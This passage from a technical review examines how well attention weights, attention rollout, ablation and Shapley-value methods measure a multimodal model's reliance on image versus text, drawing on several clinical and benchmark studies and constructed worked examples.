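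Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or a plural verb. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In a larger model that classifies sentiment, they compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Rollout barely helped there; its correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

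### What rollout leaves out

Rollout still uses only attention weights. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write out the full calculation that an attention block performs for token i:

y(i) = LN( x(i) + b + Σ W(output, h) · A(h, i, j) · W(value, h) · x(j) over tokens j and heads h )

LN is a normalisation step, x(i) is the token's existing vector and b is a constant vector. Rollout keeps the attention weights A, averaged over heads, but drops the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on. In the three-token example, the layer 2 head that attends to the question word might copy the word's grammatical features but not the information the word took from the image. The path through the question word would then carry no image information, and the image's total would fall from 0.1975 to 0.0775,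 but rollout would still give 0.1975.

Averaging the heads before multiplying also hides differences between them. Even a separate rollout for each head could not distinguish two heads that have the same attention weights but pass on different content.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is another assumption. Ferrando and colleagues criticise it because earlier research on BERT found that attention had a small effect compared with the residual connection. If the split in the example were 0.1 for attention and 0.9 for the residual connection, the image's total would fall from 0.1975 to 0.0239, and its share compared with the question would fall from 39% to 22%.

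Rollout also omits the feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector after attention and can strengthen, weaken or change the image information in it. It cannot represent evidence against an answer either, because none of its weights are negative.

Rollout is also biased towards the start of the sequence in models that generate text from left to right, because later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. In many vision-language models the image comes before the question, so the bias can inflate the image's score.

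An attention sink at the first token makes this much worse. If every later token gives 80% of its attention to the sink, rollout assigns the sink a weight of 0.4 in each layer and leaves 0.6 for all other tokens. After 32 layers, the other tokens together have a weight of 0.6³², which is less than one ten-millionth.

Later methods address some of these omissions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) scores each head using gradients and an estimate of its relevance to the output, so the result can differ between possible answers. The paper also criticises the original tests of rollout because they did not use benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model.

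Ferrando and colleagues keep the multiplication but replace the attention weights with estimated contributions. They calculate the vector T(i, j) that token j adds to the block's output y(i), including the residual connection and normalisation, and measure how close it is to that output:

contribution(i, j) ∝ max( 0, ‖y(i)‖ − ‖y(i) − T(i, j)‖ )

The double bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values, and the contributions for each token i are scaled to sum to 1. In tests on three text models and four datasets, this method identified the words behind a prediction better than gradient-based methods. It accounts for value vectors and the actual strength of the residual connection, but omits the feed-forward layers. It also sets opposing contributions to zero. In the earlier example of an image patch whose contribution opposes a word's, ignoring the residual connection and normalisation,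 the patch would score 0 and the word 1, although removing the patch would change the output.

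## How attention to the image changes during an answer

The image's share of attention can be high at one word of an answer and close to zero at the next. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) looked at attention word by word in clinical models and tested whether the models follow a patient's scan or the written report that comes with it.

### Scans with the wrong report

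The study covers four general models (LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-2 VL, Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro) and two medical ones (Med-LLaVA and MedGemma). They answered yes-or-no questions about 10,000 normal and abnormal chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset and about 2,000 eye scans from FairVLMed, some of which showed glaucoma. Each prompt included the patient's report or clinical notes.

Restrepo and colleagues then replaced either the report or the scan with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. With the wrong report, Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 lost more than 20 points on the chest X-rays, and over 60% of predictions changed from right to wrong. Replacing the scan had little effect. Many models also performed adequately with the report alone but badly with the scan alone.

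The two swaps are not fully independent tests. Both give the model a scan with one diagnosis and a report with another, and they differ only in which answer counts as correct. A model that always followed a clear report would fail the first test and pass the second. The results are strong evidence that these models follow the report when it conflicts with the scan. Both datasets also include cases where the report is inconclusive, and the results are weaker evidence about those.

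A system can also use the image only partly. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found four systems that use the X-ray but keep about half of their correct answers when the X-ray is swapped for one with the opposite label.

### Attention at "yes", "condition" and "is"

For each generated token, Restrepo and colleagues take the attention weights on the input tokens, set the start token's weight to zero and separate the rest by modality. They then add up the weights for each modality to get a text score and an image score, which are the shares of attention on the input text and the image.

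The paper doesn't report these totals or plot them, and it doesn't specify how it combines heads and layers. It shows attention maps for one chest X-ray as a model writes "yes", "condition" and "is". The pattern over the image stays roughly the same for all three words, while the pattern over the text changes. Averaging attention over the answer would hide this difference.

Restrepo and colleagues describe the case as typical of their experiments and take it as a sign that images have minimal influence on the answer. Their interpretation agrees with the swap tests, but the case adds little evidence for it, because a stable pattern of attention to the image could also mean that the model needs the same part of the X-ray each time. Attention to the text may change for grammatical reasons.

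The researchers found that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first token closely matched the model's full answer. The decision is therefore largely settled before the model generates "condition" and "is", so attention averaged over the sentence mostly reflects attention after the decision.

Setting the start token's attention to zero can also distort a curve if the other weights are not rescaled, and the paper mentions no rescaling. Suppose the start token, text and image receive 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 of the attention at one word, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 at the next. The image score doubles, although in both cases the image has a third of the attention left after removing the start token.

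### One decisive word among twenty

In Libovický's translation heatmaps, the image received weight mainly at nouns. SCOUT took means over whole reports, so a comma counted as much as a diagnosis. Newer studies measure how much words differ in their dependence on the image by checking how much the image changes the model's prediction of each one.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B on maths problems that rely on a diagram. Most tokens scored low. Numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives scored higher than function words, as did words that another model had marked as impossible to infer without the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) found that, on geometry problems, 3.2% of about a million reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total score.

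A constructed example shows what such inequality does to a mean. A model writes: "After reviewing the chest radiograph and the clinical notes provided, the overall appearance of this image is abnormal." Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the answer has 20 tokens, and only "abnormal" carries the finding. Here are two invented patterns of attention:

| Pattern | Image share at "abnormal" | Image share at each other token | Mean over 20 tokens | Mean after 20 more routine tokens |
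|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 | 0.079 |

The two patterns start with equal means, although the image gets 20 times as much attention at the decisive word in pattern A as in pattern B. If the model then adds 20 tokens of routine advice, with the same image share as the other routine words in each pattern, it appears to attend more to the image in pattern B. The finding is unchanged, but the decisive word's weight in the mean has halved from 5% to 2.5%.

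### How longer answers dilute attention

Length also changes the attention weights themselves, because every word the model writes joins the softmax and competes with the image. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, express this as a limit. Let Z(image) be the sum of the exponentiated raw scores of the image tokens, and Z(text) the same sum for the text. Then

image share = Z(image) ÷ ( Z(image) + Z(text) ) ≤ β ÷ ( β + μ · t )

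Here t is the number of text tokens, β is the largest possible value of Z(image), and μ is a lower bound on the average exponentiated score of a text token. Suppose Z(image) is 100 and each text token has an exponentiated score of 1. The image's share is 50% when there are 100 text tokens and 10% when there are 900, though the image tokens' scores haven't changed.

When the image's share of attention falls, the model can still use what it has already taken from the image. If it has written "the angle is 50 degrees", later steps can get the number from the text. The vectors of the earlier words may also hold visual information that the words don't express.

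The inequality gives little information about how fast the share must fall, because β is calculated as if every image token had the highest possible score, which makes it very large. With 1,000 image tokens and a maximum raw score of 5, β is about 148,000. If μ is 1, the upper limit on the share is still above 99% after 1,000 text tokens.

Better evidence comes from measurements by Huang and colleagues, who asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if instructing a painter who couldn't see them. The image's share of attention fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, then levelled off when text had nearly 100 times as much attention as the image. The task calls for visual detail throughout, so the decline is unlikely to mean that the model no longer needed the image.

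But dilution is not the whole explanation. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) averaged attention over all heads and layers in eight models and found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens, then declines. Dilution alone would make it fall from the first token. The highest value in any head or layer also declined, so the fall isn't just a product of averaging over heads.

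Sammani and Deligiannis include a position if at least 20% of the answers reach it, so the end of such a curve covers only the longer answers. These may come from harder questions. As shorter answers drop out, the mean can shift between positions even if attention stays constant within every answer.

### Does reliance on the image fall too?

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied QVQ-72B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, on maths questions it couldn't answer from the text alone. Attention to the image declined as the reasoning progressed. When they kept the first half of the reasoning and had the model finish without the image, accuracy fell only from 43.1% to 40.9%. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%.

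Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all image tokens after a fixed number of generated tokens. HallusionBench tests yes-or-no questions about misleading images, WeMath tests maths and LogicVista tests logic puzzles:

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
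| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

They conclude that dependence on the image is low by about token 200. The general trend supports this, but the scores for deleting the image at tokens 200 and 300 understate how much unfinished answers depend on it, because deletion can't affect an answer that has already ended. On HallusionBench, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers average only 109 tokens. If a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on LogicVista were still in progress at token 200, the overall loss of 1.8 points would mean a loss of about 7 points among those answers. The larger model still loses 4 points when the image is deleted at token 300, so some answers need the image even that late.

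The two experiments also remove different information. Sammani and Deligiannis delete the image but keep the stored vectors for the words already written, which the model computed with the image present. Sun and colleagues make the model process those words again without the image, so only what the words express remains. The small loss in their test suggests that by the halfway point the written reasoning contains most of the information the model will use.

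In *ReMAP*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the generated text fixed, scrambled the image patches and checked at each token whether the most likely next token changed. Over 697 answers from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it changed 11.73% of the time in the first eighth of an answer and 2.25% in the last eighth. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found that, on the same benchmark, attention to the image and the effect of removing the image both declined sharply during an answer.

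These tests confirm that direct reliance on the image usually falls along with attention. But even a rate of 2.25% can matter, because it amounts to about one changed token in the last 50 tokens of a 400-token answer, and that token could be the final choice.

Attention to the image may decline because the text now contains the information the model needs. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) supports this explanation. Losing access to the image harmed performance less when the text stated the attributes needed for the current question. A correct earlier answer that omitted those attributes did not help in the same way. The model may still need the image later, since another question may require other details.

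In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) conclude that models increasingly underuse the image as they reason. Their attention curve comes from a single example, but they also reinserted the image at four points during the reasoning. Attention to the image rose sharply, and average accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. This suggests that models sometimes fail to use the image when it would still improve their answers.

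Jiang and colleagues found that inserting visual information raised the probability of the correct answer more at later stages. It is less clear that the content of the inserted image causes the gain. On one benchmark, the correct part of the image did no better than a random wrong part. On another, the correct scene clearly beat a different scene but not a shuffled version of itself. Some of the benefit may come from the interruption or the extra tokens.

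### Curves, selected words and weights

The simplest improvement on the mean is a curve of attention to the image at each token position, which shows when attention changes. Plotting the number of answers at each position would also show whether the late values come from a few long answers. But averaging the curve over many answers still mixes attention at decisive words with attention at other words, because "abnormal" may be the first token in one answer and the nineteenth in another.

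Selecting the words that state the answer solves that problem. In the clinical study, these words would be "yes" and "no", or the name of the finding in a longer answer. Researchers should choose them before looking at the attention weights, because choosing the words with the most image attention would guarantee a high score.

Selection can also be automatic. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, score each token by how much the model's prediction changes when the image is altered:

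dependence(t) = KL( p(· | image, text so far) ‖ p(· | altered image, text so far) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Huang and colleagues keep the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each answer and use this selection to train models. Better training results don't show that the selection identifies every important word.

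The KL score gives the size of a change but not its direction. *A Visual Dependence-Aware Framework for Multimodal Unsupervised Continual Post-Training* (2026) compares the probability of the word actually written with a real and an empty image. A score of this kind is

signed dependence(t) = log p(word | image, text so far) − log p(word | empty image, text so far)

If the image raises the probability of "abnormal" from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log 4, or 1.39. If it raises a routine word from 0.98 to 0.99, the score is 0.01. Weighting the tokens in the 20-token example by these scores changes the mean image share to 0.53 for pattern A and 0.04 for pattern B, so the two patterns no longer look alike.

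But a weighted attention mean can understate how much an answer relies on the image. In pattern B, the weighted mean is only 0.04, even though the image quadruples the probability of the decisive word. Once researchers have measured how much the image changes each word's probability, they should report those measurements directly, because they are better evidence of reliance than the attention weights.

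Even these scores miss some of the image's influence, because they are computed with the preceding text held fixed. If the image leads the model to write "abnormal" twice, the second mention may score almost zero because the first already makes it predictable.

Scores rescaled within each answer can't show which of two answers relied more on the image. Ye and colleagues rescale the scores in each answer to run from 0 to 1 before turning them into training weights, so the highest-scoring word gets a value close to 1 even if the image made little difference to that answer.

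## Checking attention against changed inputs and Shapley values

If attention weights measure reliance, they should agree with how the output changes when someone changes the input. A 2019 dispute over text classifiers produced several ways to check this. Only some of the arguments also apply to modality averages.

### Different attention, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied models built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector h(t) for each word. An attention layer gives each word a weight α(t) and computes the sum Σ α(t) · h(t), which a final layer turns into a prediction.

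Jain and Wallace held that attention explains a prediction only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows why the model made the prediction. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

To check attention's ranking of the words, they compared it with rankings based on gradients and on how much the output changed when they left out each word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because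 a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave a strongly negative output of 0.01. They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. If every word's vector encoded the same sentiment, the weighted sum would be the same whatever the weights, as with the redundant streams in a gated film classifier.

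### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights freely and separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output number fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

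They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Forcing every weight to be equal lowered the F-score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. A model that works equally well with uniform weights is a poor test of whether learned weights explain anything. They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies without any manipulation. On the diabetes records, attention varied a lot for one of the two classes, which made the alternative weights for that class less surprising.

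Next, they trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions with attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing weights one text at a time, but it still worked. On film reviews, the second model's attention was very different from the original's, and its F-score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

Finally, they used the attention weights from both models to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation:

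| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. The imitating model's weights did much worse on three of them, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that these weights are not equally good explanations.

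The table makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The imitating model may have moved the judgment expressed by "waste" into the vector for "was" and then attended to "was". Its weights would accurately describe where it got the information, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was". On the diabetes records, the imitating model used here had also become worse at its own task, with an F-score of 0.690.

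The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which give convincing reasons for a prediction but may not describe how the model reached it. They think attention may still be useful for plausible explanations. But they agree that their own results should make anyone who wants one true account of how a model connects inputs to outputs cautious.

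### What carries over to modality averages

A statement such as "the image contributed 30%" is a claim about how the model works, so it has to be faithful to the model. Evidence that people find the figure plausible would not support that claim.

The experiment with alternative weights doesn't automatically apply to modality averages, because moving attention from "waste" to "was" leaves the text's total share unchanged. A test of those averages must move attention between modalities. Zhang and colleagues did this by editing the keys of image sinks, which moved attention to the text sink but barely changed accuracy. Their experiment is better evidence against modality shares as measures of contribution than anything in the 2019 dispute.

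Wiegreffe and Pinter's checks are easy to adapt to gates. Replacing the learned gates with equal weights tests whether a model needs them, and training from several seeds tests whether a mean gate is stable. The gate replacement test in the prostate study is similar to the equal-weights test.

The correlation test needs more care because a low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong, as *Order in the Court* (2021), whose full title describes explainable AI methods as "prone to disagreement", reminds us. For modality scores too, agreement with gradients is therefore a weaker standard than agreement with a measured change in the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) used the stronger standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by changing the attention weights of trained text classifiers. Larger weights sometimes had larger effects, but in many cases gradients predicted the effects better.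 They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### Attention maps and correct answers

Some researchers and developers also use attention to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged the attention to each image patch over heads and answer tokens, then measured how widely the attention was spread (its entropy) and how many separate regions it highlighted.

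Neither feature predicted correct answers. On 3,090 questions, their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001. The best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variance in PaliGemma and less than 1% in the other two models. On questions about whether an object was present, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 50%, the same as guessing.

Attention did contain some information about correctness. A network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached an AUC of 72.5%. A similar classifier trained on internal vectors from a single layer reached 95.6% for LLaVA but only 73.8% for PaliGemma.

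The models still needed the patches that received the most attention. Masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape doesn't predict correctness. They report no comparison with random patches, so masking any 30% of the image could cause some of the loss. However, in masking tests by Fan and colleagues, the most-attended patches in LLaVA's middle layers mattered far more than the least-attended ones, which suggests that the loss also depends on which patches are masked.

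These examples show that how concentrated attention is is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. LLaVA sometimes attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair. It could also correctly answer whether a day was rainy even when its attention was scattered across the scene.

These results test whether attention predicts correct answers, so they don't show that it fails to measure reliance. Suppose a model answers every question entirely from the image, with an image share of 0.9 each time, but half the images are too blurred for it to answer correctly. The share can't predict which answers are right because it never changes, yet the model relies on the image throughout. The classifier trained on internal vectors predicts correctness well but doesn't show whether an answer came from the image or the text. Mann and colleagues also measured attention only within the image,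 not how it was divided between image and text.

### Ablation and Shapley values for two modalities

To measure reliance, researchers can run the model with each combination of modalities. For an image and a text, this gives four scores: v(both), v(image), v(text) and v(neither). Each score could be the probability of the answer under study. Modality ablation compares two of them:

ablation effect of the image = v(both) − v(text)

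A Shapley value averages the image's effect over the two possible orders. The image can come first, when the text is still absent, or second, when the text is already there:

Shapley value of the image = ½ · [ v(image) − v(neither) ] + ½ · [ v(both) − v(text) ]

Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture and the report also mentions it, so either is enough for the model to answer "fracture". Now take a different task, in which an image shows a red light and the text explains that red means a fault. The model needs both to answer "fault". The scores could be:

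| Input | Redundant: fracture | Only together: fault |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Text only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the fracture example, removing either the image or the text alone leaves the score at 0.9, so ablation assigns each a contribution of 0, even though together they raised the score by 0.8. The image adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The text's Shapley value is also 0.4.

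In the fault example, removing either input lowers the score by 0.8, so the two ablation effects add up to 1.6, twice the total change. The image adds 0 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.4, as is the text's.

Shapley values always add up to the total change, while ablation effects often don't. But the Shapley values are identical in these two examples, even though the model needs the image in only one of them. Telling the examples apart requires another number.

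### Signed effects and the choice of reference

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, keep that number separate. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), splits the change in score into two main effects and an interaction:

main effect of the image = v(image) − v(neither)

main effect of the text = v(text) − v(neither)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

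In the fracture example, the main effects are 0.8 each and the interaction is −0.8, because the inputs overlap. In the fault example, the main effects are zero and the interaction is +0.8. An ordinary Shapley value is the main effect plus half the interaction, so it is 0.4 for each input in both examples and doesn't distinguish them.

Main effects can also be negative. CMA uses log-odds, which are positive when the model gives an answer a probability above 50%. Suppose a model diagnoses a collapsed lung from an X-ray, although the report rules it out. The log-odds could be −2 with neither original input, 3 with only the original image, −3 with only the original text and 2.5 with both. The image's main effect is then +5, the text's is −1 and the interaction is +0.5. Taking absolute values and dividing by their total gives 77% for the image, 15% for the text and 8% for the interaction. The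 percentages alone don't show that the text counted against the diagnosis. Hasić and colleagues use such percentages for display but keep the signed values for their analysis, which isn't possible with attention shares because they have no signs.

All these numbers depend on which inputs the model receives in the "neither" case. A researcher could use a blank image, an average image or another patient's image. Hasić and colleagues instead make small edits to the image and text until the model changes its prediction, and use the edited inputs as the reference. For instance, v(image) is the score for the original image with the edited text.

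These references make the result easier to inspect. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on chest X-rays, 6% of which had a hospital marker that revealed the label "abnormal". The image's average share rose from 19% to 78% when a case contained the marker. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction to "normal".

However, the scores also depend on which edits the search makes. If it changes the prediction by editing only the image, the reference has the original text. The text's main effect and the interaction are then zero by construction, even if editing the text would also have changed the prediction. Averaging over several references helps only if some of them contain edited text.

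Different methods that use Shapley values can disagree as well. Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier to name a coloured digit in an image and another to name a number in the accompanying text. The correct attribution is therefore known. They tested each method on 100 inputs per classifier:

| Method | Image's share when only the image matters | Cases with image ranked first | Text's share when only the text matters | Cases with text ranked first |
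|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28% | 64.6% | 97% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

MM-SHAP scores individual words and image regions, then combines the scores by modality. It ranked the text first in most cases where only the image mattered. InterSHAP did as well as CMA without generating edits, so these tests don't show that edited references are necessary to identify the right modality.

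Combining scores for small parts also means choosing a denominator again. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) reports both a modality's total Shapley magnitude and its average per feature. If 1,000 video features score 0.001 each and ten question words score 0.05 each, the video's share is 67% by total but 2% by average per feature. Treating each modality as one unit, as in the four-score examples, avoids this choice.

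Interactions can be large outside artificial tasks. Hasić and colleagues applied CMA to 47 dermatology cases with Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model. The interaction made up 28 to 38% of the total magnitude, depending on the length of the case description. Any split into an image percentage and a text percentage would have to divide the interaction between the two somehow.

### Credit for tests that never took place

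*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows how a reference can assign credit to missing data. The model uses six modalities, including a PET brain scan for amyloid, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test, to predict whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid up to four modalities and filled the gaps in five ways.

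The hidden modalities still received 12 to 23% of the total Shapley magnitude on average. Kamalov calls this "phantom attribution". When all four were hidden, their share rose to between 28 and 45%.

The choice of reference could mask the problem without changing the model. When Kamalov replaced missing tests with average values and used the same averages as the reference, the hidden modalities received zero credit because the substituted and reference values were identical. When the reference came from a sample of real patients, the hidden modalities received 17.8% of the credit. The zero therefore came from the calculation and doesn't show that the model ignored the substitutes.

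Phantom attribution can describe the model correctly. If software estimates a missing PET result from the spinal fluid tests, the model may really use that estimate. It would still be wrong to tell a doctor that a PET scan supported the prediction. Amyloid PET received the most phantom credit when one modality was missing, and it also changed the prediction most often when Kamalov restored the real data. The phantom credit seems to depend on how sensitive the model is to each kind of test, not on what is known about the patient.

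Such errors can spread to written explanations. Kamalov gave the attributions to language models and asked them to write reports for doctors. An increase in phantom attribution from 0 to 100% roughly doubled the odds that a claim cited a missing test as evidence. The models in this study differ much less than that, and an increase of ten percentage points would raise the odds by only about 7%. Telling the language models which tests were missing had a far larger effect, cutting the rate of such claims from 2.1% to 0.1% among the open-weight models.

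### Unnatural inputs, retraining and cost

Replacing an input with one from another case keeps each input realistic, whereas a blank or zeroed input may be unlike the model's training data. *MERIT* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) used this replacement method on a system that identifies which of four talkers a person is listening to. The system combines brain signals (EEG) with four streams that describe the person's gaze, head movements and surroundings.

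They shuffled every combination of the five streams across test cases and calculated Shapley values from the resulting accuracy. Adding the other four streams raised accuracy but nearly halved the EEG's share of the credit. An earlier test on the same dataset shuffled all the recorded signals together, so it could show that the system used the signals but not which ones.

Shuffling can also create impossible combinations of inputs. It may pair one person's eyes pointing left with another person's head movements to the right, a conflict that may never appear in the training data. CMA's mixtures of original and edited inputs have the same problem. Attention knockout leaves the input intact but puts the model in an unfamiliar internal state.

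The baseline also needs checking, because in the talker task the system still receives the candidate voices when all five recorded streams are shuffled. With the usual preparation of the audio, a simple classifier could pick the right talker from the voices alone 55.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Alavi and Williamson corrected the audio and measured the score with all recorded streams shuffled, so that accuracy that comes from the audio alone isn't attributed to the streams.

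Shapley values are also a source of confusion because they can describe either one trained model or the information in a dataset. *Lluna* (2026) keeps one model fixed and removes modalities from its input, which measures how that model uses them. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate predictor for every subset of modalities, which measures how useful each modality could be to a model designed without the others. The kidney tumour classifier shows how much a modality's use and its potential usefulness can differ, since radiomics did much better in a separate model than as one branch of the gated model.

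Chandy and colleagues point out that the estimates also depend on the training sample and the fitted model, and can vary considerably when modalities are redundant. If an X-ray and a report contain the same finding, a model may rely on the X-ray after one training run and on the report after another. Chandy and colleagues therefore calculate an interval for each Shapley value instead of a single number.

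Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of modalities: 4 scores for two modalities, 32 for five and 64 for six. That is manageable for a fixed model, but training a new model for each subset takes much more computation. Generating good references can also be slow. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it mainly for offline audits. Attention averages require far less computation, which helps explain why researchers still use them.

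### Averages and interventions on the same model

Few studies compare attention or gate averages with ablations on the same multimodal model, and even fewer compare them with modality-level Shapley values. Their results are mixed. In the BioSync sensor model, attention and ablation did not reliably rank the modalities in the same order. In the MDI bucket experiment, removing the image hurt performance most where attention per token favoured the text. Agreement was clearest in the translation models with gates below 10⁻¹⁰, where the image could affect the output only through the gate.

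In Wang and Shang's film classifier, the gates clearly disagree with the results of removing inputs. The gates favour the image side, but removing the plots hurts performance far more. Wang and Shang regard the two results as complementary because the streams mix before they reach the gates. But they also interpret differences in the mean gates between genres as differences in "modality usage", which needs the same caution. They could test this by checking whether genres with higher text-side gates lose more performance when the plots are missing.

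A fuller comparison would record the image's attention share and the four scores for each example, using the same model and inputs. Researchers could then check whether examples with a higher image share also have a larger ablation effect, Shapley value or main effect. They should report each of these comparisons separately, because attention can agree with one measure and not another. In both the fracture and the fault example, an image share of 0.5 would match the image's half of the Shapley credit, but removing the image changes nothing in the fracture example and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 in the fault example.
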